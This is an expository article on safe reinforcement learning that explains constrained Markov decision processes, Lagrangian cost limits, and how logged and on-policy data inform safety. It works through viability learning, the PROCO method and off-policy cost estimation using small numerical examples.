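# Combining logged and on-policy data in safe reinforcement learning

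## Safe reinforcement learning and its sources of data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a second number that measures harm, which the agent must keep below a limit while earning reward. Researchers study it for robots, vehicles, medical treatment and the fine-tuning of language models. Much of the difficulty comes from trial and error, because an agent that has to discover for itself what causes harm will cause some, and this matters far more on a road or in a hospital than in a simulator. One remedy is to give the agent a log, which is a fixed record of what another driver, robot or clinician did and what followed. It is harder than it may seem to determine whether a log makes the agent's own later learning safer or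 only faster.

### Reward, cost and the limit

At each step, the agent observes a state s (such as a car's position and speed), takes an action a (such as braking or steering) and moves to a next state s′. It receives a reward r and, in safe reinforcement learning, a cost c. The agent acts according to a policy π, which assigns a probability to each action in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish. The expected reward R(π) is the average total reward per episode under π, and the expected cost C(π) is the average total cost. For tasks with no natural end, both totals discount later steps by a factor γ below 1.

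The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it in much the same form:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A person chooses the cost limit d. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the model works.

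When a designer subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward, the right size for that penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind that announcement, adds that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing.

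They also address the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a wrong cost function makes an agent unsafe just as a wrong reward does. Their reply is partly a conjecture that a prohibition, such as not striking people, should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular widget. That seems plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection for the first task.

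### The multiplier as an adjustable fine

The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier λ. Training replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, in which the policy pushes the following expression up and λ pushes it down:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The two problems have the same solution. If C(π) exceeds d, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers the expression without bound, so no policy over the limit can be optimal. If the policy is within the limit, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals R(π).

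In practice the algorithm alternates between the two, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes: a gradient step up for the policy, then a gradient step down for λ. The derivative of the expression with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d), so a downward step of size α adds α(C(π) − d):

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

The maximum stops λ from going negative, which would pay the agent for doing harm.

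In a simplified example with a cost limit of d = 25, the agent has only two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 40, and the careful one earns 90 at a cost of 20. With λ = 0.4, the fast policy scores 100 − 0.4 × 15 = 94 and the careful one scores 90 + 0.4 × 5 = 92, so the agent drives fast. Its cost exceeds the limit by 15, so with α = 0.02 the update raises λ to 0.4 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.7. The scores become 89.5 for the fast policy and 93.5 for the careful one, and the agent switches to the careful policy.

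The cost is now 5 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 at each update. After three updates it is back at 0.4, and the agent drives fast again. An example with only two policies exaggerates the problem, but the problem is real. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a correction, warns that standard Lagrangian updates may overshoot and oscillate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) warns that the policy may break its limit while the multiplier is still adapting. In addition, λ rises only when the measured cost has exceeded d, so the penalty increases in response to harm that has already happened.

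### Critics and the Bellman update

The total cost of an episode gives little indication of which action was at fault. Most algorithms therefore train critics. A critic is a learned function Q(s, a) that predicts the total reward, or the total cost, that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy. Its training rests on the Bellman equation: the total from now on equals the amount at this step plus the discounted total from the next step on. For cost,

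Q_C(s, a) = c + γ × (average of Q_C(s′, a′))

where the average runs over the possible next states s′ and over the actions a′ that the current policy would take there. Put r in place of c, and the same equation defines the reward critic. An update takes one recorded transition (s, a, c, s′), computes the right-hand side from the critic's present estimates, and moves the left-hand side a little towards it. Over many updates the cost of a crash raises the predicted cost of the step before it, then of the step before that.

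*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a method for robots, uses a cost of 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, and ends the episode at the first violation. With a discount factor γ of 1, the critic predicts the probability of a future violation, and many authors call it a safety critic. With γ slightly below 1, it predicts a discounted version of that probability. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critic predicts 0.30 for the next state and action. The target for a harmless step leading there is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, so the update raises a current estimate of 0.10 towards 0.27.

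*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a single critic trained on r − λc as a baseline and notes that it adapts slowly after a large change in λ, because it has to adapt the whole function. With two critics, one for reward and one for cost, λ is used only when the algorithm compares actions. Bista gives the example of a drone that serves phone users, where cost represents slow connections and λ is 4. Flying to a crowded spot at high power is better than the policy's average action by 5.2 in reward but worse by 1.4 in cost, for a net score of 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4. Hovering at moderate power scores 2.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.0, so the algorithm prefers it.

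The Bellman update can use old data because a transition records how the environment responded to an action, regardless of which policy chose it. But the next action in the update, a′, comes from the policy now in training, so the critic must sometimes estimate the value of an action that is not in the data. Distribution shift, the gap between recorded and new behaviour, makes these estimates unreliable.

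### Three sources of data

The widely used tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sources of data by which policy collected the data and when.

On-policy data come from the current version of the policy. The limit applies to this policy's behaviour, so the average cost over a batch of new episodes is a direct estimate of C(π), which the multiplier update uses. On-policy data are also the hardest to collect, because each sample requires running a partly trained policy in the world, and a basic policy-gradient algorithm collects new episodes for every update.

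Replayed data come from earlier versions of the policy in the same training run. The algorithm stores each transition in a buffer and reuses it many times. Reuse takes only computation, because the agent already took any risk when it collected the data. After k rounds the buffer describes a mixture of policies, including the poorly trained early ones, so its average cost can differ greatly from the current policy's. A major advantage of the buffer is that it keeps growing. If the critic wrongly rates an action as harmless and the policy starts to favour it, the next round of collection adds the consequences to the buffer.

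Logged data is collected once, before training begins, and is not updated as the policy changes. It reflects the behaviour policy that produced it, which may be unknown or a mixture of many people's habits. Using a log requires no new interaction by the agent. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where the log consists of real patients' treatment histories and where they consider deploying a partly trained policy out of the question. But a log in which careful drivers kept their average cost at 5 shows only how safely those drivers drove, and a policy trained on it may do much worse. Training also cannot fill gaps in the log's coverage, the range of states and actions that it represents.

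The field uses "off-policy" for both replayed data and logs. This is often harmless when the concern is learning speed, but in safety research it obscures whether violations in the data occurred during training. The agent committed every violation in the replay buffer during the current training run, whereas any violations in a log happened before the run began.

### What the limit forbids, and when

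The CMDP limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. With the two policies above and d = 25, the best plan is to drive fast in one episode out of four, which gives an average cost of 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 and an average reward of 92.5. A quarter of the episodes still have a cost of 40, which may be acceptable if cost measures tyre wear but is plainly unacceptable if it measures injured pedestrians.

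*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways of writing the safety limit. The main division is between limits on an average and limits that must hold with probability 1, which are stricter and usually bring greater safety but lower reward. A chance constraint, which caps the probability of ever entering a forbidden state, lies between them. A limit on the average can also guarantee a chance constraint, because the probability of at least one entry cannot exceed the expected number of entries. For example, if the average is at most 0.01 entries per episode, the probability of a violation in an episode is at most 1%. A limit of zero on the average cost rules out violations with probability 1, because costs are never negative.

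Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety once training has converged from those that also try to guarantee it during training. Training only on logged data is trivially safe during training, since the agent does not act in the world until deployment.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues measured both the excess over the cost limit at the end of training and the cost rate over the whole of training, on 18 tasks in which simulated robots move through clutter. They scaled the scores so that an unconstrained agent trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, scores 1. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had an average final excess of 0.026 and a cost rate of 0.245. TRPO, a related method, finished closer to the limit with a multiplier, at 0.018, but had a higher cost rate, 0.265. With only three random seeds per task, such small gaps are weak evidence, but they show that the two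 measures can rank methods differently. The constrained PPO and TRPO agents earned only 0.24 and 0.33 of the unconstrained PPO agent's reward, respectively. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can hide harm done early in a long run, because it averages over all of training.

### The dilemma of restricted exploration

If the limit applies during training, the agent may explore only with actions that it has grounds to think safe, or may cause only a few violations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, points out that common exploration methods do nothing to avoid danger, because they choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically. Thananjeyan and colleagues illustrate the conflict between exploration and safety with a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. The robot must try a wide range of movements to learn the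 task, but it must avoid most of them to stay safe, and it has to spill a good deal of milk to learn which ones to avoid.

If an agent never commits a violation, every cost in its data is 0. A critic that predicts 0 everywhere then fits the data perfectly, since each Bellman target is 0 + γ × 0, and nothing in the data would lead it to predict any other value for the cliff beside the path. The agent has good grounds for thinking its usual actions are safe, but no basis for telling a harmless untried action from a lethal one. It must either treat every unfamiliar action as dangerous and keep to its usual ones, or try something new and risk a violation.

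*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) describes a middle course in which the agent explores close to familiar states, where any harm should be bounded and recoverable. It compares this to a newly licensed driver testing a car's handling without going to extremes. I expect this to work where warning signs come before danger, as when tyres begin to slip before they lose their grip.

 It is much less use where one small further step turns a harmless action into a disastrous one.

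A log may contain violations that the agent is not allowed to commit. Thananjeyan and colleagues use a log of such violations, which people can stage under supervision or which may come from the robot's other tasks. The log need not include any successes at the current task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) instead have the agent learn a set of safe states from prior data and then explore within it. They stress that the available demonstrations often constrain this approach.

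A count of violations alone cannot show whether a log supplies safety information that permitted exploration would not. An agent that crashes in 2% of its episodes and needs 10,000 episodes to learn its task crashes 200 times. If a log of skilled driving halves the number of episodes, the crashes fall to 100, although each episode is as dangerous as before. If a log of accidents instead halves the crash rate and leaves the number of episodes unchanged, the crashes also fall to 100. The agent has learned about danger only in the second case, and even then the log was indispensable only if permitted exploration could not have provided the same information.

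## What a log can reveal about danger

A log can contain safety information that an agent would not get from permitted exploration. Recorded accidents are the obvious source, but a log with no accidents can also contain such information. If nobody labelled the accidents, even a log with many of them can be misleading.

### Kinds of safety information

A recorded violation links harm to a particular state and action. It gives the cost critic non-zero targets, which a perfectly safe agent never collects. Researchers who train on a log alone often assume that it contains violations. For example, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) assumes a dataset with both safe and unsafe trajectories.

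Repeated harmless outcomes are evidence in the other direction. They can add an action to those that a cautious agent may take.

A known safe policy gives the agent something to fall back on. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain a cautious policy from a log or a simulator and let a second policy explore. Before each step, their algorithm SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the sum is below the cost limit, the exploring policy acts. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

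The estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned model's predictions about the environment are uncertain. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10, and the model predicts a further cost of 9 (ignoring discounting). With a penalty of 4, the total is 23, so the agent takes the action. In a less familiar state the penalty might be 8, which raises the total to 27, so the cautious policy takes over.

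Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode of training respects the limit on expected cost. The proof assumes a well-calibrated model and a fallback that is safe in every environment consistent with the prior data. The second assumption is hard to meet when the fallback comes from a log. For example, a log of careful driving is evidence that the drivers' habits are safe in the situations careful drivers get into, but an exploring agent will need those habits in other situations.

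A log also contains information about dynamics, the way actions change the state. Suppose it records plenty of braking but no crashes. From the braking, the agent learns that the car can slow by at most 6 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres to stop. If a map shows a wall 30 metres ahead and there is no room to steer, the agent can infer that the car will crash, even though the log contains no crashes. This inference depends on the braking figure, and *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) repeats a warning from earlier work that safety guarantees are only as good as the models behind them.

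The car in this example has not hit anything, so its current cost is 0, yet no action can prevent a crash. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure for all time. The car is outside the kernel at 30 metres and inside it at 40. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) extends the idea to actions. A viable action leads to a state in the kernel, and any other action leads to failure in finite time. Which actions are viable is the most useful safety information a log could provide, because it identifies the last moment at which the agent can still avoid failure.

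### How much evidence opens a shortcut

Suppose a delivery robot may try a shortcut across a yard only if the 95% upper bound on its accident probability is at most 5%. If the accident probability is p and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without an accident is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

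With no data, the bound is 100%, so the robot never tries the shortcut. Only trips along the shortcut could lower the bound, so it stays at 100% however long the robot trains. A log with 30 accident-free trips along the shortcut lowers it to 9.5%, which is still too high. With 59 such trips, the bound is just under 5%, and the robot can take the shortcut. A log with 1,000 trips along another route doesn't change the bound unless there is some reason to think the two routes are alike.

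Once the shortcut is open, the robot can add evidence from its own trips. Another 59 trips without an accident would halve the bound to about 2.5%, while an accident on its first trip would raise the bound to about 7.7% and close the shortcut again.

Now suppose the log contains 12 accidents in 100 trips. If the true probability were 5%, 12 or more accidents would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the robot can rule out the shortcut without a new accident. But a robot under this strict rule wouldn't take the shortcut without evidence that it was safe, so the accident log doesn't change its behaviour. The log would help a robot that is allowed a few violations, because that robot might otherwise have tried the shortcut. At an accident probability of 12%, its first accident would have come after about eight trips on average.

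The clean log therefore brings the strict robot more reward but does not make it safer. It can only increase the robot's accidents on the shortcut, from none to as many as one trip in twenty. The robot still needs the log because it had no permitted way to gather the same evidence itself, and whoever made the 59 logged trips took the risk instead.

### Worlds that no algorithm can tell apart

Without further information, no algorithm can work out whether the shortcut is safe, however timid the robot's rule may look. A world in which the shortcut is harmless and one in which it is lethal would produce the same log, and every permitted action would have the same consequences in both.

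Before its first move, an algorithm has only the log, so it chooses its first action with the same probabilities in both worlds. That action is permitted, so its possible outcomes also have the same probabilities in both worlds. The algorithm therefore makes its second choice on the same information, and the same applies to every later step. If it avoids the shortcut where it is lethal, it also avoids it where it is harmless and loses its benefit.

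In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) prove a version of this for repeated choices. Their learner starts with a set of actions that it knows to be safe. If even exact knowledge of the constraint on those actions couldn't show any other action to be safe, an algorithm that must stay safe with high probability can never leave the set. If the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action by c*, the algorithm loses at least c* in every round, or Tc* over T rounds.

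Sridharan and Yoo consider a case where harm is proportional to the action, at an unknown rate, and only the zero action is known to be safe. That action causes no harm whatever the rate is, so repeating it teaches the learner nothing about the rate. If small actions in every direction are also known to be safe, the learner can use them to measure the rate and extrapolate to larger actions. Sridharan and Yoo show that its total loss then grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

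Their impossibility result depends on a strict safety rule. They also give an algorithm that needs much weaker assumptions when the learner's total violations only have to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Under the strict rule, researchers usually assume some safe starting point. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) assumes a safe baseline policy, on the grounds that an agent with no information cannot ensure zero violations.

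An assumption about similarity can also distinguish the two worlds. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that may either follow an existing policy or abstain for a reward of 0. They assume that the reward for acting changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If acting earns 1 in a familiar situation and the reward falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, acting is harmless within half a unit of that situation.

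The assumption no longer helps far from anything familiar. Liaw and Plaut consider T rounds in which every situation is at distance T from the nearest familiar one. In one world, acting always earns 1, so an agent that always abstains loses T in total. In the other, the reward falls by L per unit of distance, so a single attempt loses LT − 1. Since the agent cannot tell which world it is in, no algorithm can guarantee a total loss that grows more slowly than T.

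A log is useful for safety when its contents would probably have been different if the environment were more dangerous. The 1,000 trips along the other route don't meet this requirement because they are equally likely whether the shortcut is harmless or lethal. Coverage theorems quantify this requirement.

### Danger that arrives late

A log records a collision but rarely marks the moment it became unavoidable, which may be many steps earlier. The 2026 paper *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* points out that an agent needs a policy that keeps it safe indefinitely, because it cannot stay safe by stopping just before an unsafe state.

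Discounting makes such late danger hard for an ordinary cost critic to detect. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain crash 50 steps away contributes only 0.9^50, or about 0.005, to the prediction, which a small error in the neural network can hide.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call a state "safe-yet-infeasible" if it is still safe but the agent can no longer avoid a later violation. MoViL, the method in Wang and Zhang's *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), identifies these states by elimination. It starts with all states that have no cost, removes every state from which no action leads back into the set, and repeats this on the smaller set. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for at least k more steps. As k grows, the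 set shrinks towards the viability kernel.

For example, suppose a car drives along a row of cells toward a wall. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if its distance from the wall reaches 0.

- At distance 1 and speed 2, even braking to speed 1 causes a crash, so the first round removes this state.
- At distance 3 and speed 3, braking leads to distance 1 and speed 2. This state survives the first round, but the second removes it because its only escape has gone.
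- At distance 4 and speed 3, the car can brake to speed 2, then 1, then 0, and stop one cell from the wall. No round removes this state.

MoViL learns each round from logged transitions alone. In each round, a neural network learns to predict a label, which is 1 if the transition caused no violation and ended in a state that survived the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Unlike discounted costs, these labels do not shrink as a violation gets further away. A state survives if the network estimates that at least 10% of the behaviour policy's actions there would be labelled 1. MoViL also keeps any state followed by k safe steps in the log, because staying safe for k steps from there is known to be possible.

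MoViL can recover only those viable states whose escape routes appear often enough in the log. If the logged drivers almost never braked hard, it may label a state unviable even though hard braking would have prevented a crash. Wang and Zhang prove that the method recovers the well-supported viable states if the network's errors are small and the same action in the same state always has the same result. When outcomes are random, the kernel needs a looser definition. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes states from which failure within a fixed number of steps is very likely whatever the agent does.

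Wang and Zhang first tested MoViL on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a round obstacle in its way. They trained it on 200,000 transitions and compared the result with a separate numerical solution. The overlap between the learned and true viable sets was 99.3%, against 94.5% for FISOR, an earlier method that uses discounted values. But FISOR accepted no doomed states, although it wrongly rejected 5.5% of the viable ones. MoViL rejected only 0.6% of the viable states but accepted 0.4% of the doomed ones, so someone who cares only about collisions might still prefer FISOR here.

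They then tested MoViL on 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, with three random seeds each. Its average cost stayed within the limit on every task and was about 4% of the limit across tasks. Imitation contributed to this result. The policy starts by imitating logged trajectories that were both low-cost and successful, and on the eight robot tasks imitation alone had an average cost close to the limit. The viability check then replaced doubtful actions, which reduced the cost much further but also lost some reward.

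### Faults in the record

Every calculation about the shortcut assumed that the log was a representative sample of what would happen to the robot. The following problems violate that assumption, and collecting more data of the same kind does not fix them.

Missing cost labels are the simplest fault. If the 12 accidents in 100 trips were unlabelled and the software recorded their cost as 0, the log would show 100 trips without an accident. The upper bound on the accident rate would be just under 3%, and the robot would take a route on which about one trip in eight ends in an accident.

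Unrecorded human intervention has the same effect, and it is more likely in a carefully run laboratory. Xue and colleagues describe robot operators who stop a run whenever a collision looks imminent. The recording ends in a state with no cost, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A more attentive supervisor therefore makes the robot's behaviour appear safer. If the operators had logged each intervention, it would have been valuable evidence of a near-accident.

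Hidden causes are harder to detect. Suppose workers cross the yard only when it is dry, and the log doesn't record the weather. If the yard is wet one day in five and half of all wet crossings end in an accident, a robot that crosses every day has an accident probability of 10%. A log of 10,000 accident-free crossings would put the upper bound on that probability at about 0.03%, and a longer log of dry crossings would push the bound even further below the true value.

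The hidden variable can be as ordinary as speed between two measurements. In one of Xue and colleagues' simulated tasks, a walking robot must stay below a set speed, but the log records its speed only at the end of each step, and it may have gone faster during the step. A rule that flagged any recorded speed within 5% of the limit still missed 2 of 100 known violations, and a rule with a 10% margin missed one.

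Finally, the environment may have changed since the log was made. For a policy trained in a simulator, Wendl and colleagues assume a known bound on how far the real environment departs from the simulated one, and require the fallback to be safe in every environment within that bound. An engineer could treat an old log the same way, but the bound would have to come from another source, because a log made before a change cannot show how large the change was. Current on-policy data can show this, which is one reason to combine it with logged data.

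### Logs with few or no violations

MoViL depends on recorded violations. If the log contains none, every label in the first round is 1, so no state drops out, and the same happens in every later round.

Xue and colleagues designed their method, PROCO, for this case. It uses a log of safe data, at most 100 unsafe transitions and a written description of the constraint. In one such description, the robot is unsafe when it is within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar.

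A language model receives the description and an explanation of each recorded variable, then writes a short program that labels a state as safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to make the program conservative, so that it also flags states close to danger. PROCO then checks whether the program flags all of the unsafe examples and between 10% and 30% of the states in the safe log. If the program fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, with a limit of ten queries. In the task with hazards and pillars, the first program flagged 2% of the safe states and the second flagged 40%. The third treated anything within about 0.45 metres of a hazard or 0.6 metres of a pillar as unsafe.

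PROCO also trains several neural networks on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action. It uses these networks to simulate the policy from logged states, with some random variation, and keeps the runs that enter a flagged state. It then trains a critic on these simulated violations and the relabelled log to estimate whether a state is doomed. An existing offline method then uses this critic to train its policy.

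To test PROCO, Xue and colleagues took logs for 17 simulated tasks and deleted all but 100 unsafe examples per task. They ran three existing methods on the safe logs, with and without PROCO. They counted a scaled-down cost of up to 1 as safe, although the formal aim is no violations.

| Existing method | Average cost, alone → with PROCO | Safe tasks out of 17 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
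| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

Cost and reward both fall by a large amount. A reward of 0 corresponds to the worst return in the log, and FISOR with PROCO scored between −0.03 and 0.03 on five of the 12 navigation tasks, so some of these robots may be safe largely because they achieve very little.

The simulated futures are also short, covering only one step in the main experiments. With five steps, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41, mostly on the navigation tasks, where the learned dynamics were less accurate. PROCO therefore handles delayed danger mainly by widening the forbidden zone and passing the new labels back along logged trajectories. Xue and colleagues also acknowledge that the method fails if the recorded variables do not determine whether a state is unsafe, that it does not yet work from camera images, and that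 the language model may make mistakes that the checks miss.

PROCO's ablations, which removed one component at a time, help show where the safety information comes from. FISOR alone had an average cost of 10.70. Using the written program only to relabel the log, with no simulated futures, reduced the cost to 1.27, so relabelling alone accounts for most of the improvement. The cost was 1.51 without the instruction to be conservative and 1.45 without the checks against data. The latter test removed the 100 violations and the 10–30% target together, so it cannot show how much the violations contributed.

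Most of what PROCO learned about danger therefore came from the person who wrote the constraint. The log supplied the dynamics and the places to which the labels apply, but two worlds that differed only in whether hazards cause harm could have produced the same safe log, and the written description distinguishes them. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the program instead of a language model. The 100 violations in the experiment came from data that the researchers had deleted, but on a real robot somebody would have to cause violations or find them in old records.

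## Estimating the cost of a new policy from old data

Even a log with complete and correct cost labels only measures how much harm the behaviour policy did. Before an agent runs a new policy π, it needs an estimate of that policy's expected cost, C(π). Off-policy evaluation makes this estimate from data that another policy collected. It works well when the two policies behave similarly, but training tends to steer the new policy towards actions whose cost the log leaves uncertain.

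### Reweighting logged costs

The visitation distribution d^π of a policy gives the share of its time that it spends on each pair of state and action. With a discount factor γ, it is

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Averaging the cost over d^π gives a discounted average cost per step, and dividing that by 1 − γ gives C(π).

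Let d^D be the corresponding shares in the log. If the new policy spends twice as much of its time on some pair as the log does, each logged cost there should count double. In general, the weight is w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a), and

average cost under π = average of w(s, a) × c over the log

Suppose a delivery robot spent 2% of its logged steps in a yard, where 10% of steps have an accident, and 98% on a road, where 1% do. Each accident has a cost of 1, so the logged average cost is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.012 per step. A new policy would spend 20% of its steps in the yard, so yard steps get a weight of 0.2 / 0.02 = 10 and road steps get a weight of 0.8 / 0.98 ≈ 0.82. The estimated cost of the new policy is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028 per step, more than twice the logged average.

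The weight of 10 also magnifies the effect of random variation on the estimate. A log of 1,000 steps has 20 steps in the yard, with two accidents there on average. One extra accident in the yard raises the estimate from 0.028 to 0.038.

The concentrability coefficient is the largest weight over all state-action pairs, which is 10 in this example. If the log contained no yard steps, the coefficient would be infinite, and no reweighting could recover the missing costs. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the coefficient does not depend on the reward function. It does not depend on the cost function either, since it only compares how often state-action pairs occur under the new policy and in the log. A high coefficient therefore shows that the log covers some part of the new policy's behaviour thinly, but that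 part may be harmless. The coefficient also appears in theorems on how much online exploration a log can save.

### Ten steps with two actions

Nobody knows d^π in advance, because nobody has run π. Importance weighting gets round this by weighting whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment is the same for both policies, so its factors cancel, and the weight of a trajectory is

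the product over all steps t of π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t)

where β is the behaviour policy. Multiplying each trajectory's total cost by its weight and averaging gives an estimate that is correct on average, provided that β sometimes takes every action that π might take. The calculation needs the probabilities β(a | s), which an engineer has to estimate if the log comes from human drivers.

Suppose the policy that produced the log took each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new policy takes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 if the logged action was the first, and by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 if it was the second. The average of this factor over the logged actions is 1. The average of its square, called the second moment, is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64.

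Over ten steps, the largest weight is 1.8^10, about 357, and the second moment is 1.64^10, about 141. Dividing the number of logged trajectories by the second moment gives roughly the equivalent number of episodes of the new policy. So 1,000 logged trajectories are equivalent to about 7 episodes. Over twenty steps, the second moment is nearly 20,000, and 1,000 trajectories are equivalent to about a twentieth of one episode.

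Now suppose that the preferred action is to accelerate, and that a car crashes if it accelerates ten times in a row. The new policy does so in 0.9^10, or 35%, of its episodes. The logged policy does so in an average of one episode in 1,024, so there is a 38% chance that 1,000 logged trajectories contain no crash. The estimated crash rate is then 0, and the new policy wrongly appears safe. If the log contains one crash, the estimate is 36%, which is nearly right, and if it contains two, the estimate is 71%. The method is correct on average across such logs.

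Weighting individual steps by w(s, a), instead of whole trajectories, can avoid this growth. If earlier actions don't affect the state, the weights depend only on the current action. They are then 1.8 and 0.2 at every step, and 1,000 records of a step have an effective sample size of about 1,000 / 1.64 ≈ 610. Weighting steps helps because it pools different histories that lead to the same state. It doesn't help with the accelerating car, because the car's state includes its speed and only one history leads to the top speed, so the weight there is again 357.

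### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids weights altogether. It trains a cost critic for one fixed policy:

1. Start with a critic that predicts a cost of 0 everywhere.
2. For each logged transition (s, a, c, s′), compute the Bellman target for cost, using the actions that π would take at s′.
3. Fit a new critic to these targets by regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle. Then average the predictions over the starting states and π's first actions.

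The method does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities, and it can join parts of different trajectories. Suppose a road has two stretches, and only cars that drive fast on the first reach the second. In the log, 20% of cars that drive fast on the second stretch have an accident, which has a cost of 1, and cars that drive slowly there have none. The new policy drives fast with probability 0.9 on each stretch. Ignoring discounting, the first round of regression gives a cost of 0.2 for driving fast on the second stretch. The second round gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for driving fast on the first. The policy's expected cost is 0.9 × 0.18 ≈ 0.16.

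If nobody in the log drove fast on the second stretch, the neural network in fitted Q evaluation would still predict a cost for it by generalising from other data. A prediction of 0.02 would make the final estimate about 0.016, ten times too low, and nothing in the log would contradict it. Importance weighting would also miss the danger, with an estimated cost of 0, but the missing data would show up in the weights, which should average about 1. Here they would average only about 0.19, because 81% of the new policy's episodes involve driving fast on both stretches and the log contains no such episode.

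In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) tested an earlier method, CBPL, which uses fitted Q evaluation to check its constraints. CBPL diverged on all three of their simulated robots, which they attribute to large errors on actions missing from the log. The test was somewhat unfair to CBPL, because it was designed for a small set of discrete actions and Xu and colleagues had to extend it to continuous ones. They also note that CBPL assumes a log with sufficient exploration, which real logs rarely provide.

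### Estimating the weights directly

Stationary-distribution correction estimates w(s, a) itself. COptiDICE, the method that Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, propose, combines this with the search for a good policy. It looks for the visitation distribution d that solves

maximise (average reward under d) − α × (distance between d and the log)

subject to an average cost within the limit. A second condition ensures that some policy could actually produce d: the time spent in each state must match the rate at which the policy starts there or arrives from other states. The setting α determines how strongly the method keeps to the log.

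The solution gives each logged transition a score

e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s)

where λ is the usual Lagrange multiplier and ν(s) is a learned number that serves as the value of state s. The score measures how much better the action turned out than the state's value, after paying for its cost. For one simple choice of distance, the weight is max(0, 1 + e/α). With α = 2, an action with a score of 1 gets a weight of 1.5, and an action with a score of −3 gets a weight of 0. A larger α pulls all the weights towards 1, which would reproduce the log.

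Training then repeatedly adjusts ν to satisfy the condition on arrivals, estimates the new policy's cost as the average of w × c over the log, and raises λ if that estimate exceeds the limit. The policy learns to imitate logged actions in proportion to their weights. In principle, this procedure solves a single convex problem, whereas the usual approach has to train a critic, a policy and a multiplier that all depend on one another.

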